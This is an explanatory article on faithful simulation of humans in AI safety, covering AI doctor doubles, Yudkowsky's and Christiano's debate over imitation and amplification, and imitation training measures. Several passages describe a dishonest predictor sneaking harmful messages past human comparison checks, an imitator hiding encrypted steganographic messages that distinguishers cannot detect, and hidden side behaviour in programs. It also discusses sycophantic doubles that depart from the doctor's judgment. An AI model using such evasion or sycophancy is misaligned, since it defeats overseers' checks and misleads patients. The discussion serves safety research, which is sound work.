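# Faithful simulation: predicting what a human would do or think without distorting the person

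## What it means to simulate a person faithfully

A simulation of a person is faithful if it differs from the real person only in ways that do not matter for its use. The idea comes up in AI safety because some proposals for safe AI rely on a system that predicts what a trusted human would do or conclude, then acts on the prediction. Some of these proposals also combine many copies of the simulated human to answer questions that one human could not answer alone, which researchers call amplification. People trust such a system because they trust the human, so their trust is justified only to the extent that the simulated human resembles the real one.

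Commercial products already do a modest version of this. Duan Tao, a well-known obstetrician in Shanghai, has an AI double on a health app from the Chinese company Ant Group. According to The Star's *China's overstretched healthcare looks to AI boom* (2026), Duan chose the training material: textbooks, clinical case studies, and Duan's own social media posts to capture the tone. *医生有了AI分身，看病会不一样吗* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Economic Daily*, reports that more than 2,000 doctors now have doubles on the app. One of these doctors, the sleep specialist Mao Hongjing, used to handle at most 10,000 patient visits a year, while Mao's double handled 3.68 million in one year.

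Suppose a patient asks a simulation of a doctor what the doctor would say about inducing labour a week early. The real doctor would tell her, rather curtly, to wait. The simulation gives a long, sympathetic reply that sets out the options and gently recommends the one she already favours. Even if this is the better advice, the simulation has failed, because she asked what the doctor would say and it answered incorrectly.

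The error has practical consequences. The patient's trust rests on the doctor's training and record, which are not evidence about an adviser who reasons differently. *The ethics of Ant Afu* (Wang, 2026) notes that the doubles show the doctor's photograph and can hold simulated phone calls in a voice modelled on the doctor's, so users may credit the software with the doctor's clinical authority. The patient also can't tell which of the double's departures from the doctor's reasoning are good and which are bad. A tendency to agree that made one reply kinder may lead the double to approve a plan that the doctor would have stopped.

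It can also be unclear which advice is "better". In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and put them to 25 physicians. In 24 of the 50, neither recommendation was chosen by more than 70% of the panel. The researchers then put each dilemma ten times to 12 language models, with instructions to advise as an experienced physician. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas, and how much its answers varied was unrelated to how divided the physicians were. Any one physician might be just as consistent (each answered only once), but a single fixed answer can't match both sides of a divided panel. If doctors' doubles behaved like these models, a patient who consulted three of them might get the same opinion from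 each, even when the doctors themselves would disagree.

Developers have no settled way to check for this. 姚 reports that the developers of a separate set of doctor doubles, which grew out of work at Tsinghua University, track how often doctors adopt a double's output and how much they edit it. Those figures would miss the kind double, because a doctor can happily approve a draft that he or she would never have written.

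### Adequate and faithful

The general form of the problem comes from Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, had a far more ambitious use in mind than medical advice: users tell a powerful AI to scan a human brain and run it on a computer. Let D be a physical process that would produce trustworthy and very valuable information if it ran for long enough, such as a careful person thinking about a hard question for decades. Let S_D be a simulation of D that finishes sooner. S_D is *adequate* if, for whatever purpose people would have used D, using S_D yields almost the same expected value:

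|E[value from using S_D] − E[value from using D]| ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is some small tolerance.

The definition depends heavily on what the simulation is for. A patient who wants only sound advice loses nothing if the simulated doctor gives better advice than the real one would. (Strictly, a large improvement also falls outside ε, but Yudkowsky's concern is with lost value.) The same reply may be much less useful to her if she wants to know whether her own doctor would agree to a home birth.

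Yudkowsky argues that a simulation can't be required to copy a person exactly, because the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow into large differences later. No scan captures the starting state perfectly, and any simulation that runs faster than the brain will have to leave something out. The copy's particular thoughts will therefore drift away from the original's, as would those of a second biological brain that began almost identical to the first. Since some mismatch is certain, a standard for faithful simulation has to specify which mismatches are allowed.

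Choosing which of the brain's computations a simulation must preserve requires a value judgment, because a brain computes any number of things. Yudkowsky's example is the parity of its synapse activations, that is, whether their total number is odd or even. People would mind if a simulation lost the person's honesty, but not if it got this parity wrong. People, not physics, determine which of these is the brain's function and which is a by-product, according to what they want from the brain.

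An AI that had to judge adequacy directly would thus need a full account of what people care about, which nobody knows how to give it. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this need with a simpler notion, *faithful* simulation, which would rule out the bad changes by ruling out a broader class that is easier to describe. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the same approach in work on "low impact". An AI told to fill a cauldron might build a self-replicating robot that goes on to flood inhabited areas. Listing every bad side effect in advance is hopeless, but an AI that avoids all large side effects would avoid the bad ones too. A standard of faithfulness would likewise forbid some changes that no one would have noticed, but it would still have to be loose enough that the computer need not track every quark. Whether such a standard exists is an open question. The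 analogy gives a reason to look for one but not much more, because low impact has awkward loopholes of its own, such as an AI minimising its impact by freezing everything in place.

The standard example of a simulation going wrong involves serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Yudkowsky imagines a tiny systematic skew in how the AI models serotonin, which turns the simulated human into a psychopath. It matters most that the skew is systematic, because systematic errors add up. If a million simulated synapses are each off by one unit, and the errors are independent and as often up as down, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about a thousand units, the square root of a million. If every synapse releases one unit too much, the total is off by a million. Checking one synapse at a time would reveal the same harmless error in both cases. Yudkowsky would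 nonetheless have liked to check small pieces of the brain instead of whole simulated people, while Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment that a good model's behaviour should be hard to tell from the original's.

The same applies to the doctor's double. One slightly too agreeable reply could easily have come from the doctor on a good day. But if every reply is slightly too agreeable, the double has a different character from the doctor, even though no single reply shows the difference.

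### Brain models, imitators and role-play

People use the word "simulation" for quite different systems, and evidence about one of them often says little about another.

Yudkowsky's entry concerns a model of the brain itself. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, would call it an *emulation*, a model that matches the original's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. They use *simulation* for a model that matches the outputs without necessarily reproducing those dynamics. They define faithfulness separately, as how closely a model's predictions match the biological original, so a model can be an emulation and still be a poor one. Emulating a human brain remains a distant prospect. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully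 checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. They also don't know which biological details an emulation needs.

An *imitator* is a system trained to produce what a given human would produce in the same situation. It learns from records of behaviour and need not resemble a brain internally. Christiano (2016) observes in *How common is imitation?* that copying people is routine in machine learning. Object recognition systems copy human labellers, and translation systems copy human translators. Copying one particular person is harder because the records are limited. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can convincingly reproduce the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report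 that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it, since many different people could have written the same pages and would differ on whatever the pages do not cover.

The simplest method is to tell an existing language model to answer as someone, without training it further. The instructions include a description of the person or a set of the person's past answers. When the data come from one real person, researchers call the result a *digital twin*. The model uses its general training to fill in whatever the description leaves out. A bare description seems to make very little difference. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models the age, gender, nationality and education of participants in psychology experiments, plus diagnoses and questionnaire results where available.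 The models' predictions of each participant's choices hardly changed, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Such facts reveal little about anyone, however, and a twin based on hundreds of a person's own answers might do better.

Real products don't fit neatly into these categories. The textbooks among Duan's training material record what an obstetrician ought to say, so they are evidence about Duan only to the extent that Duan follows them.

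### One person or a population

A simulation can also aim to match a group as a whole, but success at this is weak evidence that it predicts each member well, and vice versa. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors would recommend an operation, and each doctor has a simulated double. If 60 doubles picked at random recommend it, the simulation matches the group's share exactly, but the average double has only a 52% chance of agreeing with its own doctor (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If all 100 doubles recommend it, agreement rises to 60%, but the simulation badly misrepresents the group because it leaves out the view of the 40 doctors who would not recommend the operation.

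Much of the early work with language models aimed to match populations rather than individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces this work back to studies that gave a model real people's demographic backgrounds and recovered the spread of opinion in many subgroups, without testing whether each simulated answer matched the person behind it. In cooperation games, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents reproduce how cooperation develops in human groups but not the variety of individual strategies that produces it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to predict a population's answers. In emulation (a different sense from the brain researchers'), the model answers as one respondent after another and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly.

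If a proposal relies on a trusted human, the simulation has to match that particular person. Answers typical of people in general don't help if the designers chose that person for being unusually careful.

### How a predictor learns, and what later training does to it

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Because people wrote most of the documents, predicting them well requires some understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the resulting model a *base model* and compares it to an author who must work out the psychology of many characters.

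The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. On average, this penalty favours predicting what a person would do over making them wiser than they are. Suppose a doctor recommends waiting in seven out of ten cases that look alike to the model. If the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.7, its average penalty is 0.61 per case (using natural logarithms), which is the lowest possible. If it raises the probability to 0.9 because waiting is the textbook answer, the average penalty rises to 0.76.

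The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, developers reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and discourage inaccurate or harmful ones. The model is now trained to give good responses rather than to match the doctor's actual habits. If only "wait" is rewarded, the best policy is to say it every time, and if raters prefer warmth, the best policy is likewise to always be warm. A user can still tell the finished model to answer as the doctor, but its answers may show habits from post-training.

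Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on a large collection of psychology experiments, and the post-trained versions were almost always worse at predicting what participants did. The average effects were small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested models on 59 survey questions about economic matters. Base models came closer to the real spread of opinion when the models answered as individual respondents, but post-trained models generally came closer when the models stated the percentages directly. This pattern suggests that post-training leaves much of a model's knowledge about people intact but changes how it answers as one of them.

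Making a simulated person too correct can distort them as much as making them too kind. In a classic experiment, people consider an arbitrary number before they estimate a quantity, and their estimates drift towards that number. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran this kind of task on digital twins, which had to estimate the number of African countries. Twins built on one model gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Researchers call this tendency to know more and reason better than the real person hyper-rationality. The experiment does not show how much of it comes from post-training, since a base model's training data also includes the number of African countries.

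Later training does not have to make a model less like people, though. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on records of human choices, and found that this training improved its predictions of behaviour in new experiments by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect depends on whether the further training rewards matching the person or something else.

Researchers measure how far a simulation departs from the people it represents by asking both the same questions, or by comparing a simulated survey sample with a real one. They also vary a model's training or instructions and measure the change, and ask judges to tell the person from the simulation. When nobody can ask the person, researchers have to rely on theory and indirect checks.

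## The argument that a copy of a trustworthy human can be trusted

The theoretical case for relying on a simulated person begins with a simple design, the "copycat" that Christiano describes in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. A copycat is an AI that works out how its user would act in its situation and acts the same way. Since the user is never actually in the AI's situation, Christiano imagines the user operating the AI by remote control, so that the user's actions have the same format as the AI's. The AI then has to predict the user's next command from its own sensor readings. The user may know things that the sensors miss, such as what a colleague said that morning, but this only makes the prediction less certain.

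A copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". An AI told to maximise a score, such as the number of patients a hospital treats, might do it in a way that nobody foresaw or wants. A copycat won't plan to seize power unless its user would in its place. Nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance, and the argument is easy to understand. The copycat can also use ordinary problem-solving tools. If the user plans journeys carefully, for example, a route planner will help to predict the route.

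Christiano nonetheless concluded that the design is seriously flawed, partly because a machine that can't match a person exactly may come closest on the usual measures by copying the person's failures. People also disagree about whether an accurate predictor of humans would be safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that such a predictor could cause human extinction, including one about inner goals (aims a trained system pursues that differ from its training task).

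A more obvious limitation is that a copycat can do no more than its user can.

### Making the copy more capable than the person

Christiano's way around this is to have the AI imitate a person who already has help from AI. *Guardian Angels*, a 2026 proposal, has a similar aim for personal language models, which would emulate their users' values and preferences to amplify the users rather than replace them. Christiano's procedure, iterated distillation and amplification, is more ambitious and runs in rounds. H stands for the trusted human.

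1. Developers train an assistant, A₀, to answer questions as H would. It is no cleverer than H, but it is faster, and they can run many copies.
2. H takes on a question that is too big for one person, such as whether a new drug is safe. H splits it into parts, gives each part to a copy of A₀, and combines the answers. This is the amplification step.
3. Developers train a new assistant, A₁, to produce directly what H and the copies produced together. This is the distillation step.
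4. H works with copies of A₁ on harder questions, developers train A₂ to imitate that group, and so on.

In principle, the growth is fast. Suppose H always has two assistants and A₀ contributes nothing. A₁ then imitates H alone, A₂ imitates a group of three (H and two stand-ins for H), and A₃ imitates a group of seven. After n rounds, the assistant stands in for 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

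The procedure needs faithful imitation every time developers train a new assistant. If A₁ is a little more agreeable than the group it copies, H's next group will contain two overly agreeable members, and A₂ will learn from that group's answers. H can still correct the errors H notices, but after ten rounds H does only about a thousandth of the work. The argument from copying also applies only if the assistants learn by imitation. If developers instead reward A₁ for answers that the group approves of, training pushes it towards whatever wins approval.

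Yudkowsky criticized the plan in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies. One of his objections was to Christiano's comparison of the plan with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo uses a neural network to search possible continuations, finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and then trains the network to predict that move. Yudkowsky objected that the rules of Go determine who has won, but nothing outside H's group determines whether its answers are improving, so amplification can go no further than H's own thinking would eventually go. Christiano agreed, but didn't see this as a strong objection. He expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

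Yudkowsky also doubted that a group inherits the good character of its members. Christiano had described copies who live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. The person inside can't make the room order the food they like. Similarly, a kind person performing one step of a calculation can't tell whether the result will serve a good purpose. Yudkowsky asked how copies who start the day knowing only arithmetic and reach algebra by evening could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were mechanically running a program that none of them understood.

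Christiano replied that a system goes wrong because of specific optimisation pressures inside it, rather than merely because it has many parts. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still end up running a harmful search together. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and he hoped to settle it by experiment. This question would remain open even if the copy of H were perfect.

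### Why an exact copy would be safe

Yudkowsky doubted that the plan would work, but he thought it contained an important idea. If developers could build an exact imitation of a human, it would be exactly as aligned as that human, so it would be as well-meaning and no more likely to do harm. He was willing to call some people, including Christiano, reasonably aligned. An AI trained to maximise a person's approval, by contrast, might not be as well-meaning as that person.

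The advantage is clearest in what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube (call this property X). They can easily test for X by running the program on scrambled cubes and counting the moves, so they train an AI to write programs that score well on this test. But the AI might write a program that solves the cube and also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals (call this Y). This program would still get full marks, because the test measures only X.

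The developers wanted a program made only to solve the cube. They can test for phone signals once they have thought of them, but they can't write a test that covers every hidden extra behavior. A careless team can stop after training on the test for the intended task, while a careful one also has to find a way to rule out hidden extras before it can trust the result. Yudkowsky guessed that such difficulties would together plausibly add two years to a safe project.

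Exact imitation avoids the problem. If H would write an honest cube solver, an exact copy of H would too. The copy wouldn't slip anything into the program that H wouldn't, so nobody needs to list the possible Ys.

This argument is hard to fault, but mainly because it assumes the copy is exact. The copy has to match H in the situations where people will use it, which may be very different from those in its training records. It also inherits whatever H would do wrong in those situations.

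### How quickly the guarantee weakens

Real imitators are inexact, so Yudkowsky asked how fast the guarantee disappears as the copy gets worse. He answered that the rate depends on the kind of inexactness, and gave three cases.

In one case, the copy's output, treated as a string of numbers, always differs only slightly from the human's. Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to fail very quickly if something intelligent was choosing the differences. A prescription for 50 milligrams differs from one for 5 milligrams by a single character, and a few altered lines in a long program can hide a transmitter.

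In another case, the copy behaves exactly as Christiano would if he were five IQ points less intelligent. If developers knew for certain that this was the only difference, Yudkowsky thought the guarantee would still be pretty good. A slightly less intelligent Christiano might write a slow or faulty cube solver, but he wouldn't put a phone transmitter in it.

The remaining case is a copy that passes a Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a human. Yudkowsky thought this gave no protection against hidden extras. Passing shows only that the copy has no flaw the judge can detect, and people can't rely on inspection to find everything harmful in the output of an AI much smarter than they are.

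These cases suggest that the size of a difference in output is a poor guide to whether it matters. The duller Christiano would answer many questions differently and still be a faithful simulation for most purposes, whereas the altered prescription is nearly identical to the right one, yet the difference matters. Developers can't choose which kind of error training leaves behind, so they have to find out which kind they have.

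Comparing a copy with the real person may be a slow way to check whether the copy is faithful. Yudkowsky considered a scheme, as he understood it from Christiano, in which developers train a million different predictors, hoping that at least one simply aims to predict well. Where the predictors disagree, the developers ask the real human and discard the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky then imagined a bureaucracy of simulated people that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which offer an opening for sabotage. In each of those billion cases, a dishonest predictor could shift just 0.0001% of the probability from honest messages to a harmful one, and about a thousand harmful messages would get through.

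Each comparison with the human is therefore very weak evidence against the dishonest predictor. A million comparisons lower the odds in its favour by a factor of about 2.7, since 0.999999 to the power of a million is roughly 1/2.7. Lowering the odds by a factor of 1,000 takes about seven million comparisons, and each one requires a person to think for a day.

Christiano had offered the million predictors as one possible approach but had since become quite pessimistic about it. His best guess was that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor, though he called the mathematics tricky. He agreed that a system a million times slower than its rivals would be useless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

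### Imitating someone is harder than beating them

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly demands more of an AI than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that could defeat Shusaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century Go player, than one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from his, because the imitator has to reproduce his habits and mistakes as well as his strength. Yudkowsky's other example is that a human is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because this takes all of the calculator's abilities on top of the human's own.

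An AI that could imitate any human skill under close examination would probably be more intelligent than any human. This creates two problems for the plan to get a trustworthy AI by copying a trustworthy human. Dangerous AI might arrive well before AI that can imitate people exactly. Developers would also need an extremely powerful AI, which they had no reason to trust, before they could make the copy. They could accept a rougher imitation from a weaker AI, but then they would lose the guarantee that the copy can be trusted.

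Digital twins give some modern support to the claim about how difficult imitation is. Some of Zhang and Ma's twins knew how many countries Africa has but failed to reproduce people's ignorance of it. This doesn't show that a good imitator must be superhuman in general. A simulation of a doctor used only to answer questions about labour needn't reproduce how the doctor plays chess. But Yudkowsky had in mind copies that do difficult research, where nobody knows what they will encounter, and developers could safely leave out much less of the person.

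### Christiano's replies

In the MIRI exchange, Christiano wrote that he "totally" agreed with Yudkowsky about the difficulty of perfect imitation. Perfect imitation would avoid the X-and-only-X problem, but Christiano found it implausible, and his approach didn't depend on it. He intended to avoid the problem with two other methods.

The first is *informed oversight*, in which a more capable overseer examines each action an assistant proposes and tries to tell whether the assistant optimised it for some harmful side effect. The overseer can also see into the assistant's reasoning. For instance, developers might build a second system that shares the assistant's internal numbers and explains what the assistant is doing. In the cube example, the overseer would look for the reason the program uses memory so oddly, whereas an ordinary test checks only whether the cube is solved. Amplification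 supplies the overseer, because H and many copies of the current assistant should together be more capable than the next assistant, at least while it is still in training.

The second method, *worst-case training*, deals with rare failures. An assistant might behave well on every question the overseer sees but do something terrible on one question in a million. Christiano wanted developers to search for the situations in which an assistant is most likely to cause harm, prove that it won't cause any, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it won't.

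If both methods worked, developers could keep training imperfect copies that contained no harmful optimisation. The copies would "mess up all over the place", and amplification would have to make up for the lost ability, but Christiano's goal was that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". In effect, he was trying to make every copy resemble the slightly duller Christiano. Training alone doesn't produce that kind of imperfection, so the oversight has to remove the other kinds.

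Christiano called both methods hard problems, and the argument also assumes that amplification works. He saw no reason yet for extreme pessimism, but said he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed if someone convinced him that either method was impossible. He also thought that most of these difficulties would affect any approach to making advanced AI safe, including the more mathematical research that MIRI then favoured.

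Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He wanted reason to believe that imperfect copies stay good, and that imperfect copies of groups of those copies do too, before he would take a practical interest in the plan. He also wanted a way to trust the AI that does the copying, with something like a twentyfold slowdown. As things stood, he thought the plan could work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended funding Christiano's research.

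Both men accepted the exact-copy argument, but neither expected anyone to build an exact copy. Christiano's plan relies on oversight for its safety, so evidence that imitators are unfaithful counts against the plan only if the oversight would miss their errors. A developer who uses an imitator without such oversight can't claim the safety guarantee that applies to an exact copy.

### How small errors add up

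Amplification makes even rare errors important, because one answer may depend on a long chain of others. Suppose a system makes 1,000 calls to a simulated human, each with an independent 0.1% chance of an important error that nothing corrects. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 calls the chance is about 10%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%.

The risk is different if the errors are correlated. In the extreme case, the simulated human has a 0.1% chance of carrying a hidden fault that spoils every call. The chance of any failure is then only 0.1%, but a failure ruins all 1,000 answers, so the average number of errors is still one, as it is when errors are independent. Alternatively, the simulation might reliably get one kind of question wrong. If that kind makes up 0.1% of questions, a chain of 1,000 varied questions still has a 63% chance of at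 least one error, and asking again doesn't help because every copy gives the same wrong answer.

Checking works well against independent slips. If three copies answer each question and the majority answer is used, that answer is wrong only if at least two copies slip on the same question, which happens about three times in a million. Over 1,000 questions, the chance of an important error falls from 63% to about 0.3%.

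Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a small language model, along with the overall strategy and the current position, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

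p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

For p = 0.999, voting fails about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any failure in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, success would be practically impossible. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

The experiment also showed that errors were not always independent, which makes voting less reliable. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the researchers kept answers that were very long or badly formatted, which are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Discarding those answers reduced the number, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

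Questions for a trusted human are usually less clear-cut than moves in a puzzle. Each move had one right answer, and the instructions already contained the strategy. But three careful doctors may give three different and reasonable replies, so the copies have to judge one another's answers instead of just counting them. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theorem about this kind of arrangement, in which a model proposes several next steps and a selector picks one. Proposing more steps makes it more likely that a good one appears. If the selector is consistently better than chance, repeated comparisons also make it more likely to find that step.

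Copies of the overly agreeable doctor would fail this condition whenever the kind answer and the true answer differ, because each copy would prefer the kind one. Adding copies would only make the wrong choice more certain. Christiano's scheme for making groups reliable, in which three agents propose actions and vote on them, also assumes that sound agents can recognise good proposals more often than chance.

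A real human could be a more independent check, but perhaps not while relying on the same AI for help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors became more similar to a model's when they had AI assistance. Amplification gives H this sort of assistance, so H's corrections may be least independent where the copies share a mistake.

### When the person is not safe either

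The exact-copy argument assumes that the human is trustworthy, but someone who is honest and sensible in ordinary life may behave badly in a situation that no human has ever been in. A simulated person might wake up thousands of times, each time with one day to live and a fragment of a problem to solve. It might receive sudden power over millions of people, or read an argument that a more intelligent system chose only for its persuasiveness. Human cults show that people can lose their judgment under much weaker pressure. Making the copy more accurate doesn't prevent this, because an accurate copy breaks down when the person would. Running more copies doesn't help either, since an argument that persuades one will tend to persuade them all.

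Yudkowsky raised a version of this worry in the MIRI exchange. He expected that if the group as a whole ran a powerful search for outputs its members approve of, the search would find ways to manipulate them, because humans "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that this would put the plan "back to square one".

One response is to keep the simulated person in safe and familiar surroundings, with company and time to reflect, and to consult it only about matters it is ready for. Christiano has also suggested breaking questions into pieces so small that no copy ever sees enough to be manipulated. But people do some tasks worse when the work is split up. A translator who never sees a whole sentence, for example, will translate it worse. The objection also applies to most alternatives, since an AI that learns from human approval depends on human judgment too. Still, the fact that a copy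 does only what the person would do is reassuring only where there is good reason to think the person would do well.

*Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation*, a 2025 proposal, tries to deal with manipulation directly. Cole Wyeth developed it with Abram Demski, and both work on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. It begins with a trusted human, the *principal*, and an AI *advisor* that is only slightly more intelligent and that nobody has to trust. A strict protocol limits the advice the principal may use. In the most cautious version, the principal picks a mathematical statement, the advisor tries to prove it, and a program checks the proof. The principal learns only whether the check succeeded, so the advisor can influence the principal only by withholding a proof. Developers then record what the principal does with this help and train an imitator on the records. The imitator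 becomes the next principal, with its own slightly more intelligent advisor.

The extra intelligence comes from the advisor, whereas in Christiano's plan it comes from many copies working together. But the hand-over to each new principal depends just as heavily on imitation. Wyeth says imitation isn't yet faithful enough to carry out the plan in full, because imitators don't handle situations unlike their training data well enough. Wyeth expects this to improve by the time it matters, because an AI would need the same ability to be seriously dangerous, and there is no obvious reason for imitators to acquire it much later than other systems.

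Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, disagreed. A person working on a hard problem keeps learning for months, while an imitator captures the person at one moment. Byrnes gave the example of a model trained on records of a chess program improving from beginner to grandmaster. He did not believe that imitation alone would let the model keep improving far beyond human level. If developers add another learning method to keep the imitator improving, it is no longer purely an imitator, and the safety argument no longer covers it. Wyeth accepted that present models would fail the chess test, but thought that better methods could imitate how a person learns as well as what the person already knows.

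Wyeth estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if developers did everything right, and later came to doubt that the plan would work as it stood, because it is hard to limit how much computation an advisor has already absorbed in training. A simplified successor, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, also relies on imitation but identifies a different main obstacle. The imitator should have to model only the human, so its data must include everything in the outside world that affects what the human does. If the person reacts to news missing from the data, the imitator has to predict the news as well. Avoiding this would require a very carefully constructed training environment, and Wyeth does not know how hard that would be to build.

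## What an imitator learns when it cannot copy exactly

Developers train an imitator by scoring how closely its behaviour matches the person's. If the imitator can match the person exactly, any sensible score leads to the same result. If it can't, the score determines which mismatch it learns, and some mismatches are much worse than others.

### The robot that learns to fail

In the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does.

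Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would choose a robot that stacks them slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the rest over one that fails every time. But most measures of similarity to the person being imitated give the second robot a higher score.

| Measure | Robot that always fails | Robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the human in a given trial | 5% | 0.25% |
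| KL(robot‖human) | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.593 nats | 0.658 nats |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL(human‖robot) | infinite | infinite |

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average strength of the evidence, in nats, that behaviour from P gives for P over Q. The order of P and Q matters. With the robot as P and the human as Q, the robot that always fails scores ln 20, or about 3.0, because it is 20 times as likely to fail as the human. The slow robot's score is infinite, because one slow stack proves that the human wasn't responsible.

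The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It measures how much a single trial reveals, on average, to an ideal judge deciding whether the human or the robot was acting. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. With the slow robot, only a failure leaves the judge in any doubt, and failures are rare. With the failing robot, more than half of all trials are failures, and each leaves a little doubt.

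Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. A judge who only has to guess would be right 97.5% of the time with either robot. Every robot that fails in at least 5% of trials gets the same distance, 0.95, so stacking anything does not improve a robot's score on this measure.

KL(human‖robot) is infinite for both because neither robot ever stacks quickly. In practice, trained models give almost every outcome some small probability. If each robot had a one-in-a-million chance of stacking quickly, the divergence would be 12.9 nats for the failing robot and 13.1 for the slow one. The failing robot still has the lower divergence because the human never stacks slowly, so putting probability on slow stacking does nothing to reduce it.

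Developers could avoid this problem by recording only whether the blocks end up stacked. The slow robot would then match the human perfectly on every measure except the first, which even a second human would fail. But someone has to decide that the time doesn't matter, and seven seconds might matter in a medical emergency. Yudkowsky found the same kind of value judgment in the choice of which of a brain's computations to preserve.

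Christiano saw no easy and principled solution. His fallback was maximisation, in which the robot could infer the human's goal and pursue it, or try to get a high score from a rater who judges how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He thought this was sensible and the only response anyone really understood, but it brings back some of the problems that copying was supposed to avoid.

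### Two ways to train an imitator

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who worked at MIRI, compared two training rules in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*. Both start from a set of questions and a person's answers.

Under one rule, a second program called a distinguisher receives an answer and tries to tell whether it came from the person or the imitator. The imitator scores well by fooling it. This works well when answers are hard to produce but easy to check. If the person always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can tell them apart by checking the rows, columns and boxes, and the developers find out that the imitation is poor. The imitator can also score well whenever there is an efficient way to imitate the person.

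The trouble comes from differences that the distinguisher can't detect. In Taylor's example, a person produces photos of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photos with secret messages hidden in them (steganography). In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explain why a cleverer distinguisher may not help. The least significant digits of the numbers that make up a picture are close to random. An imitator could replace them with a message encrypted with someone's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message but not to decrypt it. The encrypted message also looks random, so a distinguisher without the matching private key has no effective way to notice it, even if it is more intelligent than the imitator.

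A weak distinguisher misses far more. If it can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are right. Researchers are still developing this kind of training. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses a version in which the distinguisher is a reward function that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and penalties restrain both the learner and the reward function.

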